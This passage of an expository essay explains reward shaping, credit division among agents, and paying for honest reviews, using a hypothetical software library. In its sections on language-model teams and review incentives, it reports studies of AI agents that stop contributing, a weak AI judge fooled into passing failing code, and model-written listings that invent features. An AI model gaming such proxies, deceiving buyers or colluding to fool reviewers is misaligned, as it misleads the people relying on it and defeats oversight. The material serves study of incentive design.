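A learned potential changes during training, whereas the original proof assumed a fixed one. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that vary with time $t$, using the payment

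$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t+1) - \Phi(s, t).$$

The sum still cancels, because the agent gives back the same value on leaving a state that it received on reaching it. The charge for leaving must therefore use the potential that applied when the agent arrived. Suppose A closes a ticket for 9 credits and the library then cuts the potential of closed tickets from 10 to 5. If the charge for reopening uses the new potential, A gives back 5 credits, worth 4.5 after discounting, and keeps a profit of 4.5.

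Even with correct bookkeeping, agents can struggle to learn from rewards that change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards in this way, and treats the relation between adjustment speed and learning stability as unresolved.

Potential-based payments can also fail to help an agent find a distant reward, which is why designers introduced them. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Designers usually encourage this exploration with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One potential-based method lets the agent collect these bonuses throughout the game and takes them back, with interest,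 at the end. The agent never scored a point with this method, though Forbes and colleagues ran each of its two variants only once. They attribute the failure to the interest. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that received a bonus of 1 credit would have to repay 194 credits after 50 steps.

Repaying each bonus one step later worked better, but not as well as the plain bonus with no repayment. A third method, which phased the bonus out by the middle of training, did well early on but declined as the bonus approached zero.

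Forbes and colleagues propose correcting the bonus only when it would change whether an action looks better or worse than the agent's current behavior. Over 20 runs, the best version of this method beat the plain bonus ($p = 0.038$). They also prove, under an assumption about how the agent learns, that the method preserves the best policies without taking the potential-based form. The corrections depend on running estimates of what each action is really worth, and the library lacks the accurate score that makes those estimates possible in a game.

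### A wrong goal or a false record

All these guarantees preserve the best policy under the ordinary reward, even if that reward is badly chosen. Suppose the library keeps its flat bonus of 4 credits per closed ticket and adds potential-based payments. When A plants a fault and repairs it, the added payments cancel, but A still gains 3 credits per round, so the incentive loop remains.

The ordinary reward therefore has to be sound before anyone adds to it. It could be a year-end award for the hours a change has saved, with progress payments as advances. C could then live on the advances while B waits for the award. But if the award were smaller than the advances, C would owe the difference, and someone without savings may be unable to pay.

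Alternatively, the library could drop the flat bonus and make the potential-based payments the whole reward, without ever reclaiming the balance. Discounting hardly matters over a few weeks, so let $\gamma = 1$. An agent's total is then $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ equaled $V$, the hours the library saves its users, agents would earn exactly what they improved, and no sequence of actions could profit under the loop test without a real improvement. But nobody can measure $V$ directly, so $\Phi$ is again a proxy, and errors in it can now do harm because no separate reward corrects them.

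For example, suppose $\Phi$ counts 10 credits for every closed ticket on record. A can then once again earn credits by planting faults. Each round leaves the library as it was but adds a closed ticket to the record, so A collects 10 credits and never has to reopen anything.

The library could instead subtract 10 credits for every open ticket. Opening one then costs 10 credits and closing it pays 10, so A earns nothing from a round. But a maintainer who finds a real fault and reports it also loses 10 credits, and may well not report the next one. If the library stops charging for reports, A can profit from the loop again. The library should charge whoever caused the fault, but the ticket list doesn't show who that was.

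An agent that can edit the record can get unearned reward even more easily, by marking a broken function as repaired. The cancellation will still work, even though the recorded state never existed. Taking differences stops agents from being rewarded repeatedly for the same recorded progress, but someone still has to check that the progress is real.

### Several agents at once

When several agents act together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based payments leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved the same result by another method in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011). They also proved that any other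 kind of payment may change the equilibria of some game.

The proof follows the single-agent case. Each agent $i$ may have its own potential $\Phi_i$, and the payments subtract $\Phi_i(s)$ from its expected total no matter what it does. If B couldn't gain by switching policies before the payments were added, it still can't. The payments also preserve bad equilibria. If C and D were both better off exchanging unearned thanks, and neither could gain by stopping alone, the payments won't give either a reason to stop.

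A game can have several equilibria, and the payments can affect which one learning agents reach. Suppose B and C can move the library to a better test system. If both keep the old system, each earns 4 credits immediately. If both start the move, each earns nothing at first and 10 credits when they finish one step later, which are worth 9 when discounted to the start. If only one starts the move, that agent earns nothing and the other still earns 4. It is an equilibrium for both agents to stay and also for both to move, but moving is better for everyone.

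Suppose B and C now learn by a simple version of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent values an action at its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times its current estimate for the next state. All estimates begin at zero. After trying the old system together once, they value staying at 4. After trying the move together once, they value starting it at 0, because starting brought no reward and their estimate for the half-finished state was still zero. From then on staying looks better, so they stay. If one of them tries the move again alone, it gets no reward and returns to the old system.

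If the half-finished state has a potential of 6 and the others have zero, starting the move pays $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ credits right away. That is more than the 4 for staying, so B and C choose it again. Finishing pays $10 - 6 = 4$, and the value of starting rises to $5.4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 9$, its true value. The equilibria are the same as before, but B and C have reached the better one. A poorly chosen potential can also lead them to the worse one. Devlin and Kudenko also found in experiments that such payments could change which joint policy the learners settled on.

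The guarantee for several agents depends on each agent receiving its payment for every change of state, no matter who caused it. This is awkward for a collective with a budget. If the five maintainers share one potential, each of them receives 9 credits when B closes a ticket, 45 in all, though four did nothing. Paying only the agent that acts would be cheaper, but then each agent's payments and charges would no longer cancel. A could close a ticket for 9 credits, have a second account with an empty balance reopen it and ignore the charge, and close it again. The library could take the 10 credits back from A whenever anyone reopens the ticket. But then D could cost A 10 credits just by reopening it, and A would also pay for C's mistake if a change C made brought the fault back.

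## Dividing a joint result among the contributors

Paying all five maintainers in full for every improvement costs five times as much as paying once. Splitting one payment five ways avoids the extra cost, but each agent then receives only a fifth of what its work brings in.

### Equal shares

Suppose the week's result is worth, in credits, the sum of the five agents' efforts, and an effort of $e$ costs an agent $e^2/2$ credits. One more unit of effort adds 1 credit to the result and costs about $e$, so extra effort is worthwhile until $e = 1$. If all five agents put in that much effort, the result is worth 5 credits, the effort costs 2.5 and the surplus is 2.5.

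If the collective splits the result equally, an agent gets back 0.2 credits per unit of effort and stops at $e = 0.2$. The result falls to 1 credit, the effort costs 0.1 in total and the surplus is 0.9. Each agent ends up with 0.18 credits instead of 0.5, and none of them can do better by working harder alone. Even if the other four worked at full effort, the fifth would earn 0.82 credits by staying at 0.2 and only 0.5 by joining them. Economists call this free riding, a case of moral hazard, which arises when people can hold back effort undetected.

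A cleverer way of splitting the result doesn't help. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves that if a rule can depend only on the total and must pay out exactly that total, efficient effort is not an equilibrium. Border's lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), give the idea behind the proof. Say the result is 0.1 credits short because one agent worked at 0.9 instead of 1. That agent saved 0.095 credits of effort, so to deter it the rule must cut its pay by at least that much. But the total doesn't show who slacked, so the rule has to cut the pay of all five agents by at least 0.095, or 0.475 credits in all. A rule that pays out exactly the result can cut total pay only by the 0.1 credits that the result fell.

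Holmstrom's remedy is to stop always paying out the whole result. In Border's version, each agent gets a fixed sum if the result reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. The library could pay each agent 0.8 credits for a result of 5. Full effort then leaves an agent 0.3 credits, and an agent that slacks at all loses the whole 0.8. Somebody outside the team has to keep what is left over, which is 1 credit if the result reaches 5 and the whole result if it falls short. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms exist to monitor people who work in teams. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out, however, that shareholders can take the leftover money without monitoring anybody.

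The remedy is fragile, though. If everyone expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Four agents could also work at 1.2 while a fifth works at 0.2, since the total is still 5 and each of the four would rather keep 0.08 credits than get nothing. A little bad luck leaves all five unpaid. The outsider also profits from failure, because a result of 4.99 leaves it 4.99 credits instead of 1. It could pay one agent 1 credit to slack off slightly, more than the 0.8 that agent would lose, and still keep 3.99 for itself.

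Measuring more than the total can remove the need for an outsider. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that, special cases aside, a rule can pay out the whole result and still get efficient effort if and only if

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{n-1} < m,$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $a_i$ is the number of separate kinds of effort that agent $i$ chooses and $m$ is the number of separate outputs that the collective measures. For five agents with one kind of effort each, the left side is 1.25, so two outputs are enough. A shortfall in one output and not the other can clear some agents of blame, and the collective can give them what the others lose. This wouldn't work if all five agents affected both outputs in the same way.

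### Paying for the difference an agent makes

The collective can also estimate each agent's marginal contribution, which is the value of the result with the agent minus its value without it. Wolpert and Tumer turned this into a reward that they called the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Most later work calls it the difference reward:

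$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Here $G$ is the value of the group's result, $z$ is what all the agents do, and $z_{-i}$ is the same with agent $i$ removed. Nothing agent $i$ does now can change the second term, so any action that raises $D_i$ by 3 credits also raises $G$ by 3. Potential-based payments don't change the best policy for a similar reason. In the example with five agents, each agent's difference reward is its own effort, so each agent works until $e = 1$, and the payments add up to 5. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers rules that depend only on the total, and a difference reward needs a separate estimate for every agent.

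Difference rewards also count an agent's effect on others' work. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) describes six drivers who split evenly between two routes, at a cost of 83 each. A short link is then added between the routes. By the example's cost figures, the first driver to use the link lowers its own cost by 2 but raises the combined cost of the other five by 28. Once every driver does what is best for itself, each has a cost of 92. A difference reward would count the 28 against the first driver. In simulated data networks, when each agent sent traffic along the path with the lowest cost to itself, the cost per packet was up to 32 percent higher than with rewards of this type.

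Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, compared difference rewards with giving every agent the group's score. They placed 20 learning agents at points along the routes of 300 simulated aircraft, and each agent decided how far apart the aircraft passing its point had to stay. The group's score subtracted points for delay and congestion, so a score nearer zero was better. Over 30 trials, the average score was −412.6 when every agent received the group's score and −277.0 with difference rewards. Giving each agent an equal share of the group's score would have worked the same way as giving each the full score, since dividing every reward by 20 doesn't change which action looks best to these learners.

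That comparison gave both methods 2,100 runs of the traffic simulator. Difference rewards need 21 runs per round of learning, one with all 20 agents and one without each of them, so the agents had only 100 rounds to learn in, against 2,100 with the shared score. When agents trained on difference rewards also had 2,100 rounds, they reached −219.9. Using past averages to estimate the runs that leave out an agent did nearly as well, at −232.5, with about a twentieth of the computing. Agogino and Tumer (2012) later added historical traffic data from Chicago and New York, and reported up to 80 percent less congestion than with a shared reward.

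None of these agents was a free rider, since setting a distance took no effort and the shared reward already gave them the group's goal. Each agent learned badly from that reward because the other 19 were changing the score at the same time, so the score could easily fall after an agent made a good choice. The experiment is good evidence that difference rewards make learning easier, but it did not test how they affect people who would rather do less work.

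### Overlapping contributions

Suppose B and C each repair the same fault without knowing about the other, and the repair is worth 10 credits. Without B, users would still have had C's repair, so B's difference reward is $10 - 10 = 0$. C's is also zero, so the collective pays nothing for the repair. This discourages duplicated work, but it is hard on two agents who acted in good faith, and they may avoid popular tickets afterwards. It would be better to let agents claim a ticket before they start.

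Some overlap is useful. If two reviewers each independently catch a serious fault 80 percent of the time, and catching it is worth 10 credits, one reviewer is worth 8 credits on average and two are worth 9.6, so each reviewer's difference reward is 1.6. But the collective has to include the chance of a missed fault in $G$, or the second reviewer will seem to add nothing whenever the first catches the fault.

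Suppose B writes a new search function and C writes the tool that moves users' data over to it. The result is worth 10 credits, and either part alone is worth nothing. Without B's part the result would be worth 0, so B's difference reward is 10 credits, and C's is 10 for the same reason. The two rewards total 20 credits, which is twice the value of the result.

The collective could halve the payments to 5 credits each. But if B's part takes effort worth 6 credits and C's takes 1, B will refuse and the library will lose a project that was worth doing. Or the collective could pay 10 credits each and charge each agent a nonrefundable 5 in advance. The accounts then balance if the project succeeds. If it fails, B and C lose 5 credits each and whoever holds the fees gains 10, so again someone profits from failure. Programs in training don't have this problem, because their reward is only a number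 used to adjust them and nobody has to fund it.

### Making oneself indispensable

The difference reward gives an agent a reason to make itself indispensable. Suppose B and C both know how to publish the library's weekly release, which is worth 10 credits. B usually publishes it but earns nothing from the difference reward, because C would otherwise have done it. Then B moves the procedure into scripts that only B understands. There would now be no release without B, so B earns 10 credits a week. This is an incentive loop because B can keep collecting credits for a change that left the library no better off.

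The guarantee fails here because B's earlier action changed the second term, the value without B. Wolpert and Tumer's original definition can prevent this by removing everything that an agent's actions have affected, including later effects, as if the agent "had never existed". If B had never joined, C would still know how to publish the release, so B's reward stays at zero. In a simulation, the designer can rerun the history without B. A real collective would have to guess that history, and the guess gets worse the longer B has been around. An easier check is to have C publish every fourth release, which would quickly show whether C still can.

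How often agents actually do this is an open question. Experiments on difference rewards mostly use agents that can't hide knowledge from one another.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always pays out exactly the value of the result. Imagine that the agents join the project one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the result rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average amount over all possible orders of joining. With $N$ the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ the value that a subset $S$ of them would produce on its own,

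$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ join before $i$.

When B and C repair the same fault, whoever joins first adds 10 credits and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 5. When both parts of a project are necessary, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each again gets 5.

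| Case, with a result worth 10 | Difference rewards (B, C) | Shapley values (B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Both repair the same fault | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Both parts are necessary | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Either can publish the release | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Only B can publish the release | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

As the last two rows show, B gains from becoming indispensable under this rule too, though only 5 credits instead of 10.

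The main argument for the Shapley value is fairness. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three of its properties: agents with equal contributions get equal credit, an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, and the credits add up to the whole result. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also makes an agent's total credit for two separate jobs equal the sum of its credits for each.

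A fair division can still be a poor incentive. Suppose B knows that C is already repairing a fault but writes a second repair anyway, with effort worth 2 credits. The result is still worth 10. Under the Shapley value, B receives 5 credits and gains 3, while C's pay drops from 10 to 5. B can do the same with C's next ticket, so dividing credits this way rewards a loop that difference rewards don't.

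The Shapley value also takes far more information, because the collective has to know what every possible subset of agents would have produced. That means 32 subsets for five agents and more than a million for 20. Designers usually estimate the average from a sample of the orders in which agents could join. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), a method for self-interested language-model agents, has the agents estimate their contributions and bargain over payments, partly because an agent often can't tell at the time how valuable its work will turn out to be.

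### Splitting and merging

The Shapley value depends on how many accounts the contributors use. Suppose B and C are both necessary and get half the credit each. B wrote a search function and its tests, but submits the tests from a second account. The project now lists three necessary contributors. Each joins last in a third of the possible orders and gets a third of the credit, so B's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the same work. With $k$ necessary accounts, B would get $k/(k+1)$, or 90 percent with nine. C can respond by splitting too, and if both have two accounts, each gets half the credit, as before.

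Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues showed in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* that under the Shapley value and several other ways of dividing a joint result, one agent can gain by posing as many wherever agents can join under false names. Two or more agents can also gain by posing as one. Suppose a project needs A and either B or C. A's Shapley share is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. If B and C register as a single contributor, that contributor is as necessary as A and gets half, so their combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

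Difference rewards are even easier to exploit by splitting. Every necessary account earns the full 10 credits, so B's second account earns another 10.

*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) proposes a version of the Shapley value for such open settings. It is simpler to divide the credit among pieces of work instead of accounts, so that a second account earns nothing extra. But then B can gain by splitting the search function into five interdependent files, and a reviewer has to judge whether they are five contributions.

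### Teams of language-model agents

Developers who train several language models to work together often give them all the same reward, depending on whether the team's final answer is right. There isn't much research on alternatives yet. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts 56 core methods, only four of which are for multiple agents.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one agent in a team trained with a shared reward can stop contributing. Their teams solved mathematics problems in turns, with one agent planning and the other working out the steps. They measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to its message and seeing how much the next message changed. As training went on, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often sent blank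 messages or just repeated the plan. On seven sets of problems, a team built on a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 52.0 percent, while a single agent trained on its own averaged 55.1 percent.

This behavior had a partly different cause from the free riding it resembles. The two agents were the same model with different instructions, and the reward didn't penalize either of them for effort. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to a formula in the training method that divides each conversation's effect on the model by its number of turns. When a short conversation and a long one both end in the right answer, each turn of the short one has a larger effect. Conversations in which an agent did nothing tended to be short, so training reinforced them.

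Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded each step for its influence on the next, averaged over similar steps in other conversations, and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help. With all three changes, the team averaged 58.4 percent, and a larger model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On a set of olympiad problems, the team scored 52.3 percent with the full method, 47.9 with the division restored and 45.3 without the influence reward. Influence is still only a proxy for useful work, because an agent that confidently misleads its partner also has a lot of influence. The method depends on the reward for the final answer to discourage this.

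*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies difference rewards directly. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver then gives the answer. The Thinker's reward is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, so the Thinker earns nothing for help that the Solver didn't need. The same calculation doesn't work for the Solver, because without it there is no answer. The Solver's reward is instead a mix of the team's score and its solo score.

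With one common training algorithm, the difference reward beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five sets of problems. On the largest set, it produced 5 to 11 more right answers out of 500. On some of the smaller sets it did worse, including one of 40 problems where a model got 18 right with the difference reward and 23 with the shared reward. With a second algorithm, the difference reward did better in four comparisons, worse in three and the same in three. It also needed extra computing for the solo answers, and the shared-reward runs got no extra computing to match. The difference reward probably helps a little, but it isn't clear that the benefit is worth the extra computing.

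Other recent work uses the Shapley value. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports average gains of 14 percent over other multi-agent systems and 24 percent over single agents on four sets of questions, but comparisons between whole systems don't show how much of the gain came from how they divided credit. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares three rewards for teams that check collections of documents: the agent's own success, the team's success and a Shapley-based credit. The Shapley version splits credit for a finding among the agents that made it and penalizes only the agent that made a wrong claim, whereas a shared reward would penalize every agent.

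All of these methods depend on a measure of how good the result is. Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project for a Stanford course, examined what happens when the judge is easy to fool. Teams of three agents wrote short programs together, and a weaker model scored their work from 0 to 1 without running any tests. Park ran the real tests separately and kept the results out of the training. When all three agents received the team's score, the judge gave an average of 0.75, but only 50 percent of the programs passed the tests. Having the judge grade each agent individually did no better, with a score of 0.73 and a pass rate of 48 percent. A difference reward, which compared the judge's score before and after one agent redid its part, produced a lower score, 0.63, but a higher pass rate, 60 percent.

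With five training runs per method and 50 test problems, the difference in pass rates between the shared reward and the difference reward could be chance, but the drop in overpayment is less likely to be. The drop is also hard to explain, because a difference reward still encourages an agent to raise the judge's score, including by fooling the judge. Perhaps much of the judge's score was for the conversation as a whole, and the subtraction removed that portion because redoing one part didn't change it.

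Park also reports little free riding, because replacing one trained agent with an untrained one barely changed the judge's score. But the score would also have barely changed if the replaced agent had been doing nothing. The judge's written comments are easier to interpret. The judge gave a score of 0.8 to a program that failed its tests, and praised the team for improving the code "through discussion and peer review."

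## Paying for honest checks when the right answer is unknown

Park's judge gave high scores to programs it had never run. D, who reviews changes to the library, could similarly approve changes without reading them. Reading a change properly takes time, and users may not run into any fault D misses for months. The collective therefore has to reward D for careful reviewing, just as it rewards B for careful programming. But it can't compare D's verdict with the right answer, because it asked for the review to find that answer.

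One option is to have somebody grade the reviews. The news site Slashdot did this by letting some users rate the ratings that moderators gave to comments. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) objects that somebody then has to motivate the graders too, and compares reviewers with one another instead.

### Paying reviewers to agree

Suppose D and E review every change separately, and each earns 5 credits when their verdicts match. About 90 percent of changes are sound. A careful review always reaches the right verdict but takes effort worth 0.6 credits. If both review carefully, they always agree and each nets 4.4 credits per change. If D starts accepting every change without reading it, D agrees with E on 90 percent of them and earns 4.5 credits on average for no effort. E has the same reason to stop reading. Once both accept everything, they are in an incentive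 loop, each earning 5 credits per change for reviews that help nobody.

Paying for agreement can also lead a reviewer who has done the work to report something false. In an example by Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product satisfies 85 percent of its buyers and a bad one 45 percent. Even a dissatisfied buyer should think there is a 54 percent chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. A dissatisfied buyer who is paid for matching the next report will therefore claim to be satisfied.

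Their remedy, peer prediction, pays a buyer for how well a report predicts the next one. The buyer only reports being satisfied or dissatisfied, and the system works out what this implies about the next buyer. A report of dissatisfaction implies a 54 percent chance that the next buyer is satisfied, and a report of satisfaction implies 71 percent. The score for a report $x$ is the logarithm of the probability $g$ that it implied for the next report $y$:

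$$R = \ln g(y \mid x).$$

If a dissatisfied buyer tells the truth, the average score is $0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 = -0.69$. If the buyer lies, the system's forecast is too optimistic and the average score is $0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 = -0.75$. The system can multiply the scores by 10 and add 10, so that the buyer earns an average of 3.1 credits for telling the truth and 2.5 for lying.

Each buyer does best by telling the truth if the others do, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. But the system needs all these percentages in advance, and honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If every buyer always claims to be satisfied, each earns 6.6 credits, compared with an average of 3.7 when everyone is honest. No buyer gains by being the only one to tell the truth, because a truthful report then predicts the others' reports less accurately than a false one would.

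### Subtracting agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for approving everything. They pay two reviewers for agreeing on a change, then subtract how often the two would agree if neither had looked at it. They estimate this from other changes. Let $a_D$ be the share of other changes that D accepted and $a_E$ the share that E accepted, counted on different changes. Let $m$ be 1 if D and E agree on the change in question and 0 if they don't. With a bonus of 5 credits, D earns

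$$5\,\bigl[m - a_D a_E - (1-a_D)(1-a_E)\bigr].$$

If both reviewers are careful, each accepts 90 percent of the changes. They would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82$ percent by chance, but they agree on all of them, so each earns $5 \times 0.18 = 0.9$ credits per change. If D accepts everything and E is careful, they agree on 90 percent of the changes, which is also the rate expected by chance, so D earns nothing on average.

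| How D and E review | D's average pay for agreement | D's average pay after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Both carefully | 5 | 0.9 |
| D accepts everything, E is careful | 4.5 | 0 |
| Both accept everything | 5 | 0 |
| Both accept only short changes | 5 | 2.5 |

D now earns 0.3 credits after effort by reviewing carefully, and nothing by accepting everything. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reports form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. In their model, a reviewer who makes no effort is right half the time.

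The payment shrinks as faults become rarer. If 99 percent of changes were sound, a careful reviewer would earn only 0.1 credits per change, and the bonus would have to rise from 5 to more than 30 credits to cover the effort.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Suppose half of all changes are short, and D and E accept the short ones and reject the rest without reading any. They always agree, but by chance they would agree on only half of the changes, so each earns 2.5 credits, far more than for careful work. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes reviewers can learn only one thing about each change. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that a student grading an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance. They prove that if reviewers share such easily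 obtained information, no scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty earns the most, unless its designer knows in advance how the reports should be distributed.

It is less clear whether reviewers would coordinate like this in practice. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people paid under such schemes reported truthfully, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

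### Occasional checks against the truth

The collective can avoid this problem by occasionally finding out the right answer. Suppose a trusted maintainer reviews a random share $q$ of the changes again. On those changes, D's pay depends on how much more often it agrees with the maintainer than expected by chance. On the others, D receives the same fixed sum whatever the verdict. E's verdicts no longer affect D's pay, so the two have no reason to coordinate.

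Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful. Gao and colleagues prove that paying for agreement between reviewers whenever the maintainer doesn't check increases the number of checks needed, though it might seem a natural way to reduce it. Their proof covers every scheme of the general kind they study.

The library's figures show why. Say the bonus is 30 credits instead of 5. A careful reviewer then earns $30 \times 0.18 = 5.4$ credits on a checked change, and one who judges by length earns nothing. Careful reviewing covers its cost if $5.4q > 0.6$, so the maintainer has to check just over 11 percent of the changes. Now suppose the library pays for agreement with E on the unchecked changes. D and E can earn 15 credits on each of these by judging length. Careful reviewing beats this only if

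$$5.4 - 0.6 > 15(1-q),$$

which means checking more than 68 percent. A larger bonus barely helps, because it also raises the reward for coordinating.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) replies that the theorem's assumptions already make peer prediction worth zero spot checks, so it is no surprise that it doesn't help. In the library, the comparison depends on D and E settling on length as their rule. If they never do, paying for agreement could work without checks. A collective that can manage the 11 percent doesn't have to rely on that. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class.

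The library can also plant changes it already knows to be faulty among those it checks. If half of the checked changes are planted, a careful reviewer earns 15 credits per check, and checking 4 percent is enough. This works only if reviewers can't recognize the planted changes.

The maintainer should also judge without reading D's review, or a persuasive D could influence the answer that determines D's pay. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) calculates how much such influence can weaken the incentive to be honest. If a report can shift the probabilities of the reference answer by up to $\varepsilon$, and the payment varies by up to $L$ credits with that answer, the advantage of honest reporting shrinks by at most $2L\varepsilon$. With $L = 30$ and an influence of 5 percentage points, the advantage could shrink by up to 3 of its 5.4 credits. Doubling the bonus doesn't help, because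 it doubles both the advantage and the possible loss. Using a source D can't influence for half of the cases halves the possible loss.

### How large a penalty has to be

Until now D has risked only a bonus, which isn't much of a deterrent if somebody offers D more to approve bad work. Suppose A pays D 20 credits to accept a faulty change. Let $g$ be this gain and $p$ the chance that the others detect the deal. If they do, D forfeits the 20 credits and loses a further $L$. On average, cheating brings D $(1-p)g - pL$, so it doesn't pay if

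$$pL \ge (1-p)g.$$

With $g = 20$ and $p = 0.1$, the right side is 18 credits, so the loss must be at least 180. At $p = 0.2$ a loss of 80 is enough, and at $p = 0.5$ a loss of 20 is enough. The chance $p$ is lower than the share of reviews that the collective audits, because audits miss some bad deals. If the collective audits a fifth of reviews and uncovers half of the bad deals among them, $p$ is 0.1.

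The usual way to impose such a loss is to take a stake in advance. Tendermint, for example, is a method by which the computers running a blockchain agree on its next block. The operators of these computers post a stake and lose part of it if they misbehave, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of Tendermint designs.

#### Agents who are wrongly accused

Audits can also be wrong. If an audit policy wrongly convicts honest reviewers in 2 percent of reviews, a penalty of 180 credits costs them 3.6 credits per review on average. The penalty also has to be larger, because honest reviewers sometimes pay it too. If $f$ is the chance of a wrongful conviction, the condition becomes $(p-f)L \ge (1-p)g$, which gives $L \ge 225$ in this example. Honest reviewers will leave unless the library pays them enough to cover this risk. If honest and dishonest reviewers are equally likely to be convicted, no penalty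 can deter cheating.

It helps to overlook a normal number of complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated online market where language models wrote product descriptions and often invented features to win sales. The platform saw complaints but never learned which claims were false. It lowered a merchant's reputation $r$ by

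$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\; d-\tau),$$

where $d$ is the complaint rate, $\tau$ is the rate that the platform forgives and $c$ sets the overall severity. They set $\tau$ at 7.5 percent because about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. The factor with $\lambda$, about 3.6, makes complaints cost a trusted merchant more, since buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely.

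Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 to 96 percent under the other penalties. But the rule leaves some room to cheat. If 30 percent of misled buyers complain, a merchant can mislead one buyer in ten and stay at exactly 7.5 percent.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote, although it reduced the liars' sales. Fabrication fell substantially only when the system also sent merchants whose ratings had dropped a note telling them to reconsider their recent behavior. When the models kept this note in memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Yang and colleagues attribute this to self-interest, because merchants who could lie without losing reputation kept lying, but those merchants never received the note. In a version where the note appeared every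 round, models became honest even when lying carried no penalty, so much of the effect may come from the note's wording. The experiments did not include merchants who collude, for example by filing complaints against a rival.

#### Agents who cannot pay

For D, a stake of 180 credits is nine weeks' pay. A rule that requires it would restrict reviewing to agents with savings, who aren't necessarily the best reviewers. If the most an agent can lose is $L$, the collective has to make up for this with a better chance of detection:

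$$p \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

An agent with 20 credits to lose needs a detection chance of 50 percent, and an agent with nothing to lose needs certain detection.

The collective could hold back part of D's pay until D has built up a stake, but until then it has to limit what D can gain by cheating. It could start D on minor changes, where a bribe would be worth 2 credits instead of 20, and check those reviews more often. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, a loss of 8 credits is then enough. A reputation that is hard to earn can also serve as a stake, provided D can't escape a bad one by opening a new account.

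### Rewarding those who report collusion

The audit condition is hard to meet when only the participants in a deal can see it. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose paying one of the participants to reveal the deal. Every agent posts a stake $S$ when it joins. If $n$ agents plan to collude, any one of them can collect the stakes of the other $n-1$ by reporting the plan anonymously before the group carries it out.

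As with paid thanks, C and D can't profit from staging a plot and reporting it unless the library adds its own credits to the reward.

An agent might still accuse innocent colleagues. To discourage this, the informer also has to put up a stake of $S$ and loses it if the manager rejects the report. If the manager accepts a false report with probability $\varepsilon$, the accuser's expected gain is

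$$\varepsilon(n-1)S - (1-\varepsilon)S = S(n\varepsilon - 1).$$

False reports are unprofitable only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/n$. For a supposed plot of five agents, the manager has to accept fewer than one false report in five. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough stake makes false reports unprofitable, but $S$ multiplies the whole expression, so a larger stake changes only how much the accuser wins or loses.

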